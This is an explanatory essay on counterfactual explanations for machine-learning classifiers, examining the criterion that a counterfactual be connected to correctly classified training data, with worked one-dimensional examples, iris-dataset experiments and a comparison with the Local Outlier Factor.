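# Connectedness to training data as a criterion for counterfactual explanations

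## Counterfactual explanations and the search for a nearby one

A counterfactual explanation accounts for an automated decision by describing a slightly different case in which the decision would have gone the other way. For example, a bank's software rejects a loan application, and the applicant is told that she would have got the loan with a higher income. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people subject to automated decisions in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation had set off a dispute over whether they have a right to an explanation. They argued that a person can understand a decision, contest it or work towards a better one without learning how the software works. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed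 39 papers that offered algorithms for producing counterfactual explanations.

Most of these algorithms look for a small change that reverses the decision. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) argued that the changed case should also be connected to the training data by a path along which the prediction never changes.

### A refused application

Verma and colleagues imagine that Alice applies to a bank for a mortgage. The bank uses a classifier, a function that takes the description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of classes, here "grant" or "refuse". The description consists of four features: Alice's income, credit score, education and age. Written as numbers, these features give a point in four-dimensional space, and the set of all such points is the feature space. It includes a point for every applicant the bank has seen, but also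 a vast number of combinations that no applicant has presented, including some that no applicant could.

The bank fitted the classifier to training data, a collection of earlier applications whose correct class is on record, by adjusting the function until its output matched the recorded class for most of them. A training point is correctly classified when the two match. The fitted function returns a class for every point in the feature space, including points far from the training data. It therefore divides the space into prediction regions, one for each class, and the surface between regions is the decision boundary. A prediction region can consist of several separate pieces. For example, the points at which the classifier grants a loan might form one large area and a few small ones elsewhere.

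Alice's application is the original case, *x*, and it lies in the "refuse" region. A counterfactual, *e*, is a point in the "grant" region, usually not far from *x*. In the example the bank might tell her to raise her income by $10,000, or to get a master's degree, or to do some of each. An extra $50,000 would also get her the loan, but the smaller figure is obviously the more useful one. (The advice assumes that the bank will still be using the same classifier when she comes back.)

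In the general form given by Wachter and colleagues, a counterfactual explanation states that a classifier returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. The statement describes only the classifier. In their example, one person trusts another because the second is a Capricorn. It is true that the first person would think otherwise of a Gemini, but this tells us nothing about Capricorns. A counterfactual explanation can likewise be accurate about a classifier whose reasons are bad.

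### The nearest counterfactual

A great many points would reverse the decision on Alice, so a method has to choose among them, and the usual choice is the closest. Write *f* for the classifier and *d* for a measure of distance between two points. The basic problem is then:

minimise *d*(*x*, *e*) over all points *e* in the feature space, subject to *f*(*e*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

The difference *e* − *x* is the change reported to the applicant. The search is for the point on the decision boundary nearest to *x*, and its answer lies just beyond that point.

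A constraint of this sort is awkward for the standard tools of optimisation, because the output of *f* jumps from one class to the other. Wachter and colleagues therefore let *f* return a numerical score, choose a target score *y*′, and turn the constraint into a penalty:

min over *e*, max over *λ*, of *λ* (*f*(*e*) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *e*).

The first term grows as the score at *e* moves away from the target, and the second grows as *e* moves away from *x*. The number *λ* sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. When *λ* is small, minimizing the sum keeps *e* close to *x*, and the score misses the target. So they solve for *e*, increase *λ*, and repeat until the score is close enough to *y*′. Because the search can settle in a local minimum, they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

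The counterfactual that a search finds depends on how it defines "closest". Wachter and colleagues tested this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They searched for the smallest changes that would make the network predict an average grade. With squared Euclidean distance (the sum of the squared changes in each feature), the search assigned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 to race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search still produced unrealistic grade-point averages, changing one student's from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. Grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so a change of five points in the average counted as small. Once they scaled each feature by its spread in the data, the same two students got counterfactual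 averages of 2.9 and 3.5.

The distance that they recommend as a first choice builds this scaling in:

*d*(*x*, *e*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *e*ₖ| / MADₖ, summed over the features *k*.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, the typical gap between the feature's values and their median. A change in income thus counts as large or small relative to how much incomes vary. Summing absolute rather than squared changes also favours solutions that leave most features unchanged, and an explanation that mentions two features is easier to understand than one that mentions twenty.

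Better scaling makes absurd answers rarer but does not rule them out, because the search may return any point in the feature space that is close to *x* and on the other side of the boundary. Verma and colleagues therefore treat closeness to the training data as a separate aim, which requires adding another penalty to the objective. A counterfactual *e* can be close to *x* but far from the training data, since the shortest way across the boundary may lead out of the area that the data occupy.

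Another reason for caution about the bare problem is that it already had a different use. Computer security researchers solve the same minimisation to find adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Wachter and colleagues describe DeepFool, a well-known algorithm for finding them, as computing counterfactuals under another name. They add that the altered images seem to fall slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that coming from a possible world matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close. Laugel's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"*, likewise finds no formal difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. They differ in purpose, since an attacker wants a change that nobody notices, while an explanation is useless unless its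 reader can see the change.

### Explaining from queries alone

A post hoc explanation explains a classifier that has already been trained. How hard it is to produce depends on what information is available to the explainer (the program that generates the explanation). Wachter and colleagues, despite their title, use a fair amount. Their optimiser follows the gradient of the network's output, and their distance requires statistics about the data. Laugel's thesis considers a much stricter setting, in which the explainer has the original case and can query the classifier for the class of any other point. It has no access to the model's type, its internal parameters, the training data or any other data.

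The restriction is realistic. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a physician using a diagnostic tool, who presumably doesn't know which model it uses or which patients it learned from. A company may want to protect a trade secret, and privacy rules may prevent access to the records. An explainer that needs only queries is also convenient because it works with any classifier and keeps working after the owner retrains the classifier.

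With enough queries, an explainer can map the decision boundary around *x* as finely as anyone likes and confirm that a proposed counterfactual receives the other class. But it cannot learn from queries where the training points lie. Suppose the classifier grants the loan at *e*. It may do so because the training data contain successful applicants much like *e*, or the prediction may be an artifact of how the model was fitted, unsupported by training examples. The classifier returns "grant" in both cases, so an explainer that has only the replies cannot tell the two apart.

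This need not matter when a classifier is only used to predict, because classifiers are fitted to get answers for cases outside the training data. But an explanation presents the particular point *e* as something to learn from or aim at. In their 2019 paper, Laugel and colleagues return to the physician, for whom an explanation that rests on no existing medical case would be useless and possibly dangerous. In a 2017 paper, much the same group aimed to describe the classifier, "not the reality it is approximating", and accepted that the points they generated might be absurd. That position is coherent and may well be right for someone debugging a model, but it is harder to defend to Alice, who intends to act on the answer.

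### Three search methods

Experiments on connectedness have concentrated on three methods, which differ in what they minimise or maximise and in how they explore the feature space.

Growing Spheres, the method in the 2017 paper, samples points at random in a small ball around *x* and shrinks the ball until every point in it has the same class as *x*. It then samples in successively wider shells until some point receives the other class, and takes the closest such point. A second stage resets that point's features to their original values, starting with the smallest change, as long as the class stays reversed. For one article that a news-popularity classifier had marked unpopular, this left changes in two of 58 features.

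*Generalized Inverse Classification* (Lash, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced HCLS, short for "hill-climbing + local search", to find changes that would lower a patient's predicted risk of heart disease. When used for counterfactuals, HCLS searches within a fixed distance of *x* for the point with the highest predicted probability of belonging to the other class. In each round, it tries several random changes to single features, moves any resulting points that are too far from *x* back within the limit, and keeps the best one if it raises that probability.

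*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE. The method uses a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate points, to generate a balanced sample of both classes around *x*. It then fits a decision tree (a branching series of simple tests on the features) to that sample and extracts the rules that would reverse the decision with the fewest changed conditions. For example, a jobless 22-year-old without a car who was refused a loan of 10,000 might learn that a clerk with a car would be approved.

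Laugel's thesis adjusts all three methods to suit a test of individual counterfactuals. LORE returns rules, each of which covers a whole block of feature space, so the adapted version applies the rule's changes to *x* and checks the result against the real classifier, because the tree is only an approximation. If the class has not changed, the method draws random points from the block until it finds one for which it has. For Growing Spheres, Laugel keeps the sampling stage but drops the resetting of features, which could move the point into a different piece of the prediction region. HCLS gets a budget equal to the distance from *x* to the nearest training point that the classifier assigns to the other class, so that at least one real example is always within reach. HCLS can still fail to reverse the decision, since it may get stuck at a point from which no small change helps.

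The methods also differ in how strictly they rely on queries alone. Growing Spheres needs only the predicted class. LORE assumes unlimited queries and knowledge of each feature's range of values. HCLS needs a probability as well as a class, and in its original form it sets the size of its random changes by the standard deviation of each feature in the training data. These standard deviations give very limited information about the data. They show how widely incomes vary among past applicants, but not which combinations of income, age and credit score any of them had.

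Suppose one of these methods returns a point *e* for Alice, with an income $10,000 higher and everything else unchanged. A single query confirms that the classifier grants the loan at *e*, and the distance from *x* is easy to compute. But the search doesn't show whether any training example supports the prediction at *e*.

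## What it means for a counterfactual to be connected to training data

Laugel and colleagues tie the prediction at *e* to the training data through a path. Suppose the bank's records include Ben, a past applicant whom the classifier correctly puts in the "grant" class. Alice's counterfactual application is connected to the training data if gradual changes can turn it into Ben's and the classifier grants the loan at every stage. If every such path includes applications that the classifier refuses, Ben's case does not support the counterfactual, however similar the two applications look.

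### A path of constant prediction

A correctly classified training point *a* justifies the counterfactual *e* if *f*(*a*) = *f*(*e*) and there is a function *h* from the interval [0, 1] to the feature space such that:

- *h* is continuous;
- *h*(0) = *a* and *h*(1) = *e*;
- *f*(*h*(*t*)) = *f*(*e*) for every *t* from 0 to 1.

Here *h*(*t*) is the point a fraction *t* of the way along the path from *a* to *e*. The requirement that *f*(*a*) = *f*(*e*) is redundant, since it is the last condition at *t* = 0.

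The path must start from a training point, because otherwise any counterfactual could be justified by a path from itself to itself. The classifier must also classify that training point correctly. Suppose Carla's recorded class is "refuse" but the classifier grants her a loan, and she is the only past applicant in a small, separate piece of the "grant" region. A counterfactual in that piece would be connected only to Carla's case, which was a refusal. This condition depends on the accuracy of the records. Laugel assumes that the training labels are correct but concedes that the assumption is debatable.

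The path must be continuous because otherwise *h* could stay at *a* and then jump to *e*, and a single correct training point would justify every counterfactual of its class. The constant prediction prevents the path from crossing the decision boundary. If there are more than two classes, the path must stay in the class of *e*, not just avoid the class of *x*. For example, if the bank's classifier could also answer "refer to a loan officer", a path through referred applications would not count.

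The path can be long and winding. Its points come from the feature space, so there need not be any training examples between *a* and *e*. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a version of the review by Verma and colleagues, describes the link as a "continuous set of datapoints", which a reader could take to mean a series of observed cases. That would be a much stricter requirement, which other authors have since proposed.

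Whether a counterfactual *e* is connected depends on the classifier, the training data and *e* itself, but not on the original case *x*. The same test applies to any point in the feature space. Two points lie in the same piece of a prediction region if a path of constant prediction joins them. All counterfactuals in a piece are therefore connected if it contains at least one correctly classified training point. Otherwise, none of them is connected, and the piece is an unsupported region.

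A counterfactual counts as connected even if it is linked to only one training point, and that point may be very unusual. *Ijuice* (Kuratomi, Miliou and colleagues, 2024) measures how often this happens with JUICE, their earlier algorithm, which links each counterfactual to a single training example. It defines outliers as the least typical 5% of training examples in the desired class. Across 14 datasets, an average of 9.5% of the counterfactuals were linked to an outlier, about twice the rate expected from picking training examples at random. In the worst dataset, 47.3% were. The average probably overstates the problem, since the same connected piece may also contain ordinary examples that JUICE did not look for. The paper's remedy is to consider the *k* training examples closest to *x* and count how many of them are connected to the counterfactual.

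### Replacing the path with a chain

A program cannot query the classifier at all of the infinitely many points on a path, so Laugel and colleagues replace the path with an epsilon-chain. Given a distance *d* and a positive number *ε*, an epsilon-chain from *e* to *a* is a finite sequence of points *e*₀, *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ in the feature space, with *e*₀ = *e* and *e*ₙ = *a*, such that *d*(*e*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ₊₁) < *ε* at every step. The counterfactual *e* is *ε*-justified by *a* if *a* is a correctly classified training point and there is an epsilon-chain from *e* to *a* on which *f*(*e*ᵢ) = *f*(*e*) for every *i*.

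In their paper, "justified" and "unjustified" formally refer to this chain version, so a justified counterfactual is justified relative to some *ε* and need not have a continuous path.

Any continuous path yields a chain, however small *ε* is. The path *h* is continuous on a closed interval and therefore uniformly continuous, so for any *ε* > 0 there is a *δ* > 0 such that *h*(*s*) and *h*(*t*) are less than *ε* apart whenever *s* and *t* are less than *δ* apart. If *n* is a whole number greater than 1/*δ*, the points *e*ᵢ = *h*(1 − *i*/*n*), for *i* = 0, …, *n*, form a chain from *e* to *a* with steps shorter than *ε*. The chain stays in one class because the path does.

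The converse is false, because a long step can jump over a thin strip of the other class. Suppose a classifier that uses only income grants loans from $50,000 to $60,000, refuses them between $60,000 and $60,500, and grants them again from $60,500 upwards. All the successful applicants in the training data earned more than $60,500. A counterfactual with an income of $55,000 then lies in an unsupported region, since every continuous path to a successful applicant crosses the strip. With *ε* = $1,000, however, a chain can step from $60,000 to $60,500 and continue to a successful applicant, so the counterfactual counts as justified. Any *ε* of $500 or less prevents this.

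Shrinking *ε* separates any two pieces that have a gap between them, but some pieces have no gap. Take a decision tree that classifies loan applicants as "grant" if income is at most $60,000 and the credit score is above 700, or if income is above $60,000 and the score is at most 700, and as "refuse" otherwise. The two "grant" areas meet only at the corner where income is exactly $60,000 and the score is exactly 700, and that point is classified as "refuse". No continuous path connects the two areas without leaving the "grant" class, yet for every *ε* a chain can cross between them near the corner. This contrived case shows why Laugel and colleagues call the chain condition, as *ε* approaches zero, only a weak version of the path condition.

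The chain condition never excludes a connected counterfactual, but it can let in an unconnected one. If *ε* is larger than the distance from *e* to *a*, the chain needs only one step, and the condition requires only that the two points have the same class. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends making *ε* as small as possible, though a small *ε* requires more computation.

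The chain also makes the scale of the features matter again. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars does not affect the original definition, because continuous paths stay continuous. But in a chain, a single *ε* limits steps in income, credit score and age together, so the largest step allowed in each depends on how *d* weights them.

### Finding chains by clustering

To look for a chain, a program can sample many points from the feature space and keep those that the classifier puts in the same class as *e*. It then adds *e* and a correctly classified training point *a*, and links every pair of points less than *ε* apart. Laugel calls the resulting graph an *ε*-graph. A chain from *e* to *a* through the sampled points exists exactly when both lie in the same connected component, meaning a set of points that can all reach one another along the links.

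Laugel finds the components with DBSCAN, a widely used clustering algorithm. DBSCAN has two settings, a radius (here *ε*) and a number called minPts. A point is a core point if at least minPts points, including itself, lie within the radius. Starting from a core point, the algorithm adds every point within the radius, then every point within the radius of any core point it has just added, and so on until it finds no new points. With minPts = 2, a single neighbour makes a point a core point, so the cluster grows until it covers a whole component. DBSCAN labels points with no neighbours as noise, and these are the components of size one.

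R-universe's *Density-based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise (DBSCAN)* gives the same equivalence. Setting minPts to 2 or less amounts to single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose nearest members are closest, and here stops once the nearest groups are more than the radius apart. The page recommends starting with a minPts of at least 3, because higher values suppress more noise. That is sensible for finding dense groups in data but would be a mistake here, because a thin string of single points is a valid chain.

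If *e* and *a* end up in the same cluster, a chain connects them, since the cluster contains its links. A strip thinner than *ε* could still lie between two neighbouring links, and further queries between them might find it. If *e* and *a* end up in different clusters, they may still be connected, because the sample may have missed the connection. Suppose the only connection between two large areas is a narrow corridor, longer than *ε*, that takes up a thousandth of the sampled volume. With 500 points drawn uniformly, the chance that none lands in the corridor is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, and the two areas will then appear as separate clusters although a path joins them.

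A search near *x* can also miss a connection if the sampled area is too small. The path may leave that area and come back, or lead to a different training point. Laugel and colleagues illustrate this with a cluster that, inside a ball around *x*, is not connected to the nearest suitable training point. A wider search shows that the cluster is connected to the second-nearest one. Their procedure therefore keeps widening the sampled area before classifying a cluster as unjustified, but the result still depends on a finite sample.

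### Features without intermediate values

The definition assumes that features can change gradually. Income can pass through every value between $50,000 and $60,000, but there is nothing between "clerk" and "driver", so an unordered category can never change along a continuous path. Taken literally, the definition would let a training example justify a counterfactual only if the two matched on every categorical feature, including occupation. Laugel holds that connectedness is not properly defined for such features and applies it only to numerical data.

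One way around this is to code each category as 0 or 1 and let the path pass through the fractions in between. The classifier will assign a class to a point whose value for "clerk" is 0.4, but that result means little, as it did when the law-school search set race to 0.3.

Epsilon-chains seem more promising, since they already consist of jumps. They need a distance that covers both numerical and categorical features. *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on software for generating counterfactual explanations, gives a common one, the Gower distance. For a numerical feature, it divides the size of the change by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it counts 0 if the two values match and 1 if they differ. A change of occupation therefore counts as much as going from the lowest income in the data to the highest. If *ε* is small enough to keep income steps small, no chain can change occupation,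 and if it is large enough to allow that change, a chain can also cross the entire income range in one step, along with any strip of refusals in between. A different weighting of the features could avoid this, but someone would have to decide how large a difference in income should count as much as a change of occupation.

Kuratomi and colleagues drop the common distance and define the smallest step separately for each type of feature. A binary or categorical feature switches value, an ordered one moves to the next level, and a continuous one moves along a grid that normally has 100 steps. The grid is finer where the data are denser, so each step covers about 1% of the data. Their algorithm, iJUICE, builds a graph in which every point has the desired class and neighbouring points differ by one such step. A counterfactual is justified if a path in this graph connects it to a training example.

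The order of the steps can matter. A route from a clerk without a car to a driver with one can go through a clerk with a car or a driver without a car, and the classifier may grant the loan to only one of them. Some intermediate points may also be impossible for the applicant, such as one that would make her younger. iJUICE never returns such a point as the counterfactual but allows it as a link. This is consistent with the original definition, which requires a path to exist but doesn't require anyone to follow it. The grid has the same weakness as *ε*, since a strip of the other class can fall between two grid points.

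Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, restate the criterion as a requirement for a finite path of points, all with the same prediction, that leads to a training example the classifier gets right. Most of their results assume true-or-false features. They don't specify how long a step may be, but they measure distance by the number of features that differ, so the natural reading is that each step changes one feature. Their version also applies to the classifier as a whole, whereas Laugel and colleagues test one counterfactual at a time. The classifier yields good counterfactual explanations for *x* only if every point outside the region around *x* has such a path.

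### Convexity, influence and the data distribution

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Connectedness requires only that some path between them does. In a horseshoe-shaped "grant" region, the straight line from one tip to the other crosses refusals, but a path around the bend joins them. Checking the straight line from *e* to a training point can therefore quickly confirm that *e* is connected, but *e* may still be connected if the line crosses the boundary. Asher and colleagues prove a result about convexity, but it concerns the region around *x* and how often the prediction flips as changes to *x* accumulate.

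Connectedness does not identify the training examples that caused a prediction. Laugel contrasts it with a method by Mayank Kabra and colleagues, who measure influence by changing the labels of training examples, retraining the classifier and seeing how far the prediction moves. A training point *a* can justify *e* without having influenced the prediction, and the classifier might still grant the loan at *e* if Ben had been left out of the training data. A refused applicant just across the boundary may have strongly influenced where the boundary runs, but can never justify a "grant". Laugel describes the justifying examples as ones that the classifier gets right "for similar reasons", but this is an interpretation, since the definition does not refer to reasons. If the whole "grant" region is in one piece, every correctly classified successful applicant justifies every counterfactual in it,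 however different their circumstances.

Connectedness also differs from lying within the data distribution, the part of the feature space where real cases occur. A prediction region can extend unbroken far beyond the data, and a counterfactual at its far end is connected even though it resembles no real applicant. An unsupported region can also lie in the middle of the data. In one of Laugel's illustrations, a small random forest (a classifier that combines several decision trees) learns to classify iris species using two flower measurements, and predicts one species in a small isolated square inside the region of another. A counterfactual in that square has ordinary measurements but no path to a correctly classified flower of its predicted species.

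Adversarial examples show that a case can be connected to training data from a class without looking like that class. Laugel trained a neural network on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and it classified 99% of the test images correctly. Laugel then changed 1,000 test images too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the network read each one as a different digit. For each changed image, Laugel found the closest training image that the network correctly read as that digit, and queried the network at 10,000 points along the straight line between the two. The network gave the same answer at every point in all 1,000 cases, so an image that any person would read as a 4 can be connected to a genuine 9.

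## Why a nearby counterfactual may not be connected

A counterfactual can lie very close to both the original case and the training data without being connected to any of the training data. Closeness is the distance between two points, while connectedness depends on how the classifier labels the points between them. For the same reason, an altered digit can be connected to training images that it does not resemble.

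The distance *d*(*x*, *e*) does not involve the training data, so two counterfactuals can be equally close to Alice's application even if one is in a piece of the "grant" region with hundreds of successful applicants and the other is in a piece with none. If a small unsupported region lies between *x* and the main "grant" area, the nearest counterfactual is in the small region, so minimizing distance can even lead to an unconnected counterfactual. Laugel and colleagues suggest that this is why HCLS did slightly better than Growing Spheres when they tested both for connectedness. HCLS searches for a high predicted probability, so its counterfactuals may lie farther from *x* and fall outside the unsupported regions more often. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a counterfactual sometimes has to be farther from *x* to be connected.

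Data proximity, the closeness of *e* to training points of its own class, seems to be a better guide. If Alice's counterfactual application is almost identical to Ben's, and the classifier correctly grants Ben his loan, the data seem to support her counterfactual.

### A ratio for data proximity

Laugel and colleagues treat data proximity and connectedness as complementary requirements, and they measure data proximity with a ratio. Let *a*₀ be the training point closest to *e* among those that the classifier correctly assigns to the class of *e*. Then:

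*P*(*e*) = *d*(*e*, *a*₀) / (distance from *a*₀ to its nearest neighbour among the other correctly classified training points of that class).

A value of about 1 means that *e* is as far from the nearest real case as that case is from the next one, and a value of 10 means it is ten times as far. We divide by the distance between the real cases because a $5,000 gap in income is large where applicants are crowded together and ordinary where they are sparse. Only one real case has to be near, since Laugel and colleagues hold that a single similar case is enough to make a counterfactual plausible.

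They add that *P* is the same as the Local Outlier Factor with *k* = 1. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed this factor in *LOF* (2000) to measure how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. Their motivating example has a sparse cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the dense one. If the points in the sparse cluster are farther apart than the stray point is from the dense cluster, no fixed distance limit can flag the stray point without also flagging the whole sparse cluster.

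The factor takes three steps to compute. Write *k*-distance(*o*) for the distance from a point *o* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour.

- The reachability distance from *p* to *o* is reachₖ(*p*, *o*) = max{*k*-distance(*o*), *d*(*p*, *o*)}.
- The local density at *p*, written lrdₖ(*p*), is 1 divided by the average of reachₖ(*p*, *o*) over the *k* nearest neighbours *o* of *p*.
- LOFₖ(*p*) is the average of lrdₖ(*o*) / lrdₖ(*p*) over the same neighbours.

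Points deep inside a cluster have a factor close to 1, and isolated points have a larger one.

Now set *k* = 1 and compute the factor for *e*, using only the correctly classified training points of its class. The nearest neighbour of *e* is *a*₀. Let *a*₁ be the nearest neighbour of *a*₀. Each average has a single term, so

LOF₁(*e*) = reach₁(*e*, *a*₀) / reach₁(*a*₀, *a*₁).

The denominator is just *d*(*a*₀, *a*₁), because the nearest neighbour of *a*₁ cannot be farther from it than *a*₀ is. The numerator is the larger of *d*(*a*₀, *a*₁) and *d*(*e*, *a*₀). Dividing gives

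LOF₁(*e*) = max{1, *P*(*e*)}.

So the claim of Laugel and colleagues holds when *P* is at least 1. Below 1, *P* keeps falling as *e* approaches *a*₀, while the factor stays at 1. (Breunig and colleagues count *p* among the data, whereas the machine-learning library scikit-learn leaves a new point out of the other points' neighbourhoods. The result is the same unless there are ties.) This difference between *P* and the factor hardly matters for finding outliers, which have a ratio well above 1, but it means that the factor cannot be used to rank counterfactuals that lie close to the data.

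A more practical worry is that *k* = 1 makes the score depend on only two training points. Breunig and colleagues found that even in a single bell-shaped cluster, the spread of the factor stabilises only when *k* reaches about 10, and they advise using at least that many neighbours. They also assume that the data contain no duplicates. If *a*₀ has an exact copy in the training data, the denominator of *P* is zero. They suggest counting only neighbours at different positions when computing the factor, which would also work for *P*.

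### An example in one dimension

Suppose the bank describes each applicant by one number, which can be negative. The classifier grants a loan if the number is between −10 and 1 or between 1.1 and 1.3, and refuses otherwise. The training data contain four successful applicants, at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.98, and one refused applicant, at 1.05. The classifier gets all five right.

An applicant at *x* = 1.07 is refused a loan. The nearest point at which the classifier grants one is *e* = 1.1, 0.03 away. The successful applicant nearest to *e* is at 0.98, a distance of 0.12, and that applicant's nearest successful neighbour is at 0.8, a distance of 0.18. So *P*(*e*) = 0.12 / 0.18 ≈ 0.67, which means that the counterfactual is closer to a successful applicant than that applicant is to any other successful one. The counterfactual scores well on this measure, but it lies in an unsupported region, because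 every path from 1.1 down to 0.98 crosses the refusals between 1 and 1.1, and there is no successful applicant between 1.1 and 1.3.

With *ε* = 0.05, no step of an epsilon-chain can cross the 0.1-wide gap, so the test correctly finds no connection. With *ε* = 0.15, a single step leads from 1.1 to 0.98, and the counterfactual counts as justified. The successful applicants are between 0.18 and 0.3 apart, so an *ε* chosen to match the spacing of the training data would also let a chain cross the gap.

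An applicant at *x* = −10.2 is also refused. The nearest counterfactual is −10, at a distance of 0.2. The successful applicant nearest to that counterfactual is 10.2 away, at 0.2, and that applicant's nearest neighbour is 0.3 away. The ratio is 10.2 / 0.3 = 34. No past applicant was anywhere near the counterfactual, yet it is connected, because the classifier grants the loan at every point from −10 to 0.2.

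For the applicant at 1.07, the boundary at 1 is another possible counterfactual, which is a little farther away than 1.1 but is connected. For an applicant at 1.35, the nearest counterfactual is 1.3, which is neither connected nor especially close to the data.

| Original case *x* | Counterfactual *e* | Distance *d*(*x*, *e*) | *P*(*e*) | LOF₁(*e*) | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 1 | No |
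| 1.07 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 1 | Yes |
| −10.2 | −10 | 0.2 | 34 | 34 | Yes |
| 1.35 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 1.78 | 1.78 | No |

A counterfactual can have data proximity, connectedness, both or neither, so one does not imply the other. A better threshold for *P* would not help. Suppose a second classifier also grants every loan between 1 and 1.1. It gets the refused applicant at 1.05 wrong but still classifies the four successful applicants correctly, so *P*(1.1) is still 0.67. However, the point 1.1 is now connected. Because *P*(1.1) is the same for both classifiers but connectedness differs, no rule based on *P* alone can be right for both.

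*P* compares *d*(*e*, *a*₀) with the distance from *a*₀ to the next successful applicant, which doesn't determine whether *e* is connected. With Euclidean distance, *e* is certain to be connected if it is closer to *a*₀ than the decision boundary is, because the straight line between them then never reaches another class. The applicant at 0.98 is only 0.02 from the boundary, while the counterfactual at 1.1 is 0.12 from the applicant, so it doesn't meet this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The applicant at 0.2 is 0.8 from the boundary, yet −10 is connected to it from 10.2 away.

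The example also shows that adding one training point can greatly change a ratio based on only two. Adding a successful applicant at 0.97 raises *P*(1.1) from 0.67 to 12, because the applicant at 0.98 now has a very close neighbour. Adding one at −6 instead lowers *P*(−10) from 34 to about 0.65, because the new applicant is so far from the others that a distance of 4 is small by comparison. Neither addition changes whether the counterfactual is connected.

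Disconnection is easy in one dimension, because any strip of refusals between two points blocks the only path. With two features, a path can go around an obstacle, so refusals must completely enclose the unsupported region, either alone or together with the edge of the feature space. Whether fitted classifiers produce such regions is an empirical question.

### Two small experiments on iris flowers

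Laugel and colleagues illustrate both properties on a version of the iris dataset with two measurements per flower. The classifier is a support vector machine, which uses the training points nearest its boundary to position it. Its kernel lets the boundary curve. They trained it on 70% of the 150 flowers and explained its predictions for the other 45.

In a test of data proximity, a classifier trained with scikit-learn's default settings got 80% of the held-out flowers right. For one randomly chosen flower, Growing Spheres returned a counterfactual with *P* = 0.82, while HCLS returned one with *P* = 12.98. Both methods used the same flower and the same classifier, so the gap comes from what they search for. HCLS looks for a higher probability, and this took it far from the training flowers.

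Across the test set, 39 of the 45 HCLS counterfactuals (86.7%) had a ratio between 0 and 3. The other six had ratios of around 14. The range from 0 to 3 is generous, since it includes both counterfactuals right beside a real flower and counterfactuals three times as far from the nearest flower as that flower is from its own nearest neighbour.

The test of connectedness used the support vector machine with one setting, *C*, changed to 50. The model was then 73% accurate on the held-out flowers, and its prediction regions included two small pieces that contained no training flowers. For a flower near one of these pieces, both HCLS and Growing Spheres returned a counterfactual inside that piece. Overall, 17.8% of the counterfactuals were not connected to the training data. That matches 8 of 45, though the paper does not make clear whether the figure covers one method or both.

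Laugel and colleagues describe *C* = 50 as strong regularisation, and say that it forced the classifier to create the empty regions. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a model simple, and in scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.SVC* its strength is inversely proportional to *C*. The default is 1, so *C* = 50 makes the penalty fifty times weaker than usual and leaves the boundary freer to bend around individual training flowers. The 17.8% figure still stands, but the likely cause is weak regularisation. The lower accuracy is consistent with overfitting, although the drop from 80% to 73% amounts to only three flowers. This one setting does not establish how classifiers in general come to have such regions.

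The two experiments show that each kind of failure occurs, but not how often a counterfactual passes one test and fails the other, since Laugel and colleagues used different classifiers and did not report both scores for the same counterfactuals. Some of the 39 HCLS counterfactuals with moderate ratios may be unconnected, and the six remote ones may all be connected, like −10 in the example above.

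Two pictures in Laugel and colleagues' main 2019 paper show classifiers trained on 80% of the two-measurement iris data, each of which is right on 78% of the remaining flowers. One is the random forest with the small isolated square. The other is a support vector machine that predicts the same species in a corner far from any training flower. A check on distance to the training data would flag the corner. It is much less likely to flag the square, which has training flowers around it, especially if the check ignores their species. Because the two accuracies are equal, a user could not tell from test results which kind of region to expect.

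### Outlier checks in recent generators

The distinction matters in practice because newer methods use the Local Outlier Factor to keep their counterfactuals realistic. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) presents a method for cases where each query to the classifier costs money. The method fits a statistical model to the classifier's outputs so far and uses it to choose the most informative next query. In the benchmarks, it needed fewer than 80 queries on average, while some competing methods needed thousands.

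ACE discards a candidate as an outlier unless its local outlier factor is below 1.5. This cut-off corresponds to a score of −1.5 in scikit-learn, which reverses the factor's sign so that larger values mean more typical points. The published code uses 20 neighbours by default and gives the outlier detector no class labels.

Leaving out the labels weakens the check further. In the one-dimensional example, the training point nearest to the counterfactual 1.1 is now the refused applicant at 1.05. That applicant's nearest neighbour is 0.07 away and the counterfactual is 0.05 away, so the factor with *k* = 1 is exactly 1. With *k* = 2 it is 0.93. The unconnected counterfactual passes comfortably, and it does so partly because someone who was refused a loan is close by. The connected counterfactual at −10 has a factor of 34 and fails. (Twenty neighbours would need a larger dataset, but adding more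 points to the example would not make the factor depend on the classifier's decisions between them.)

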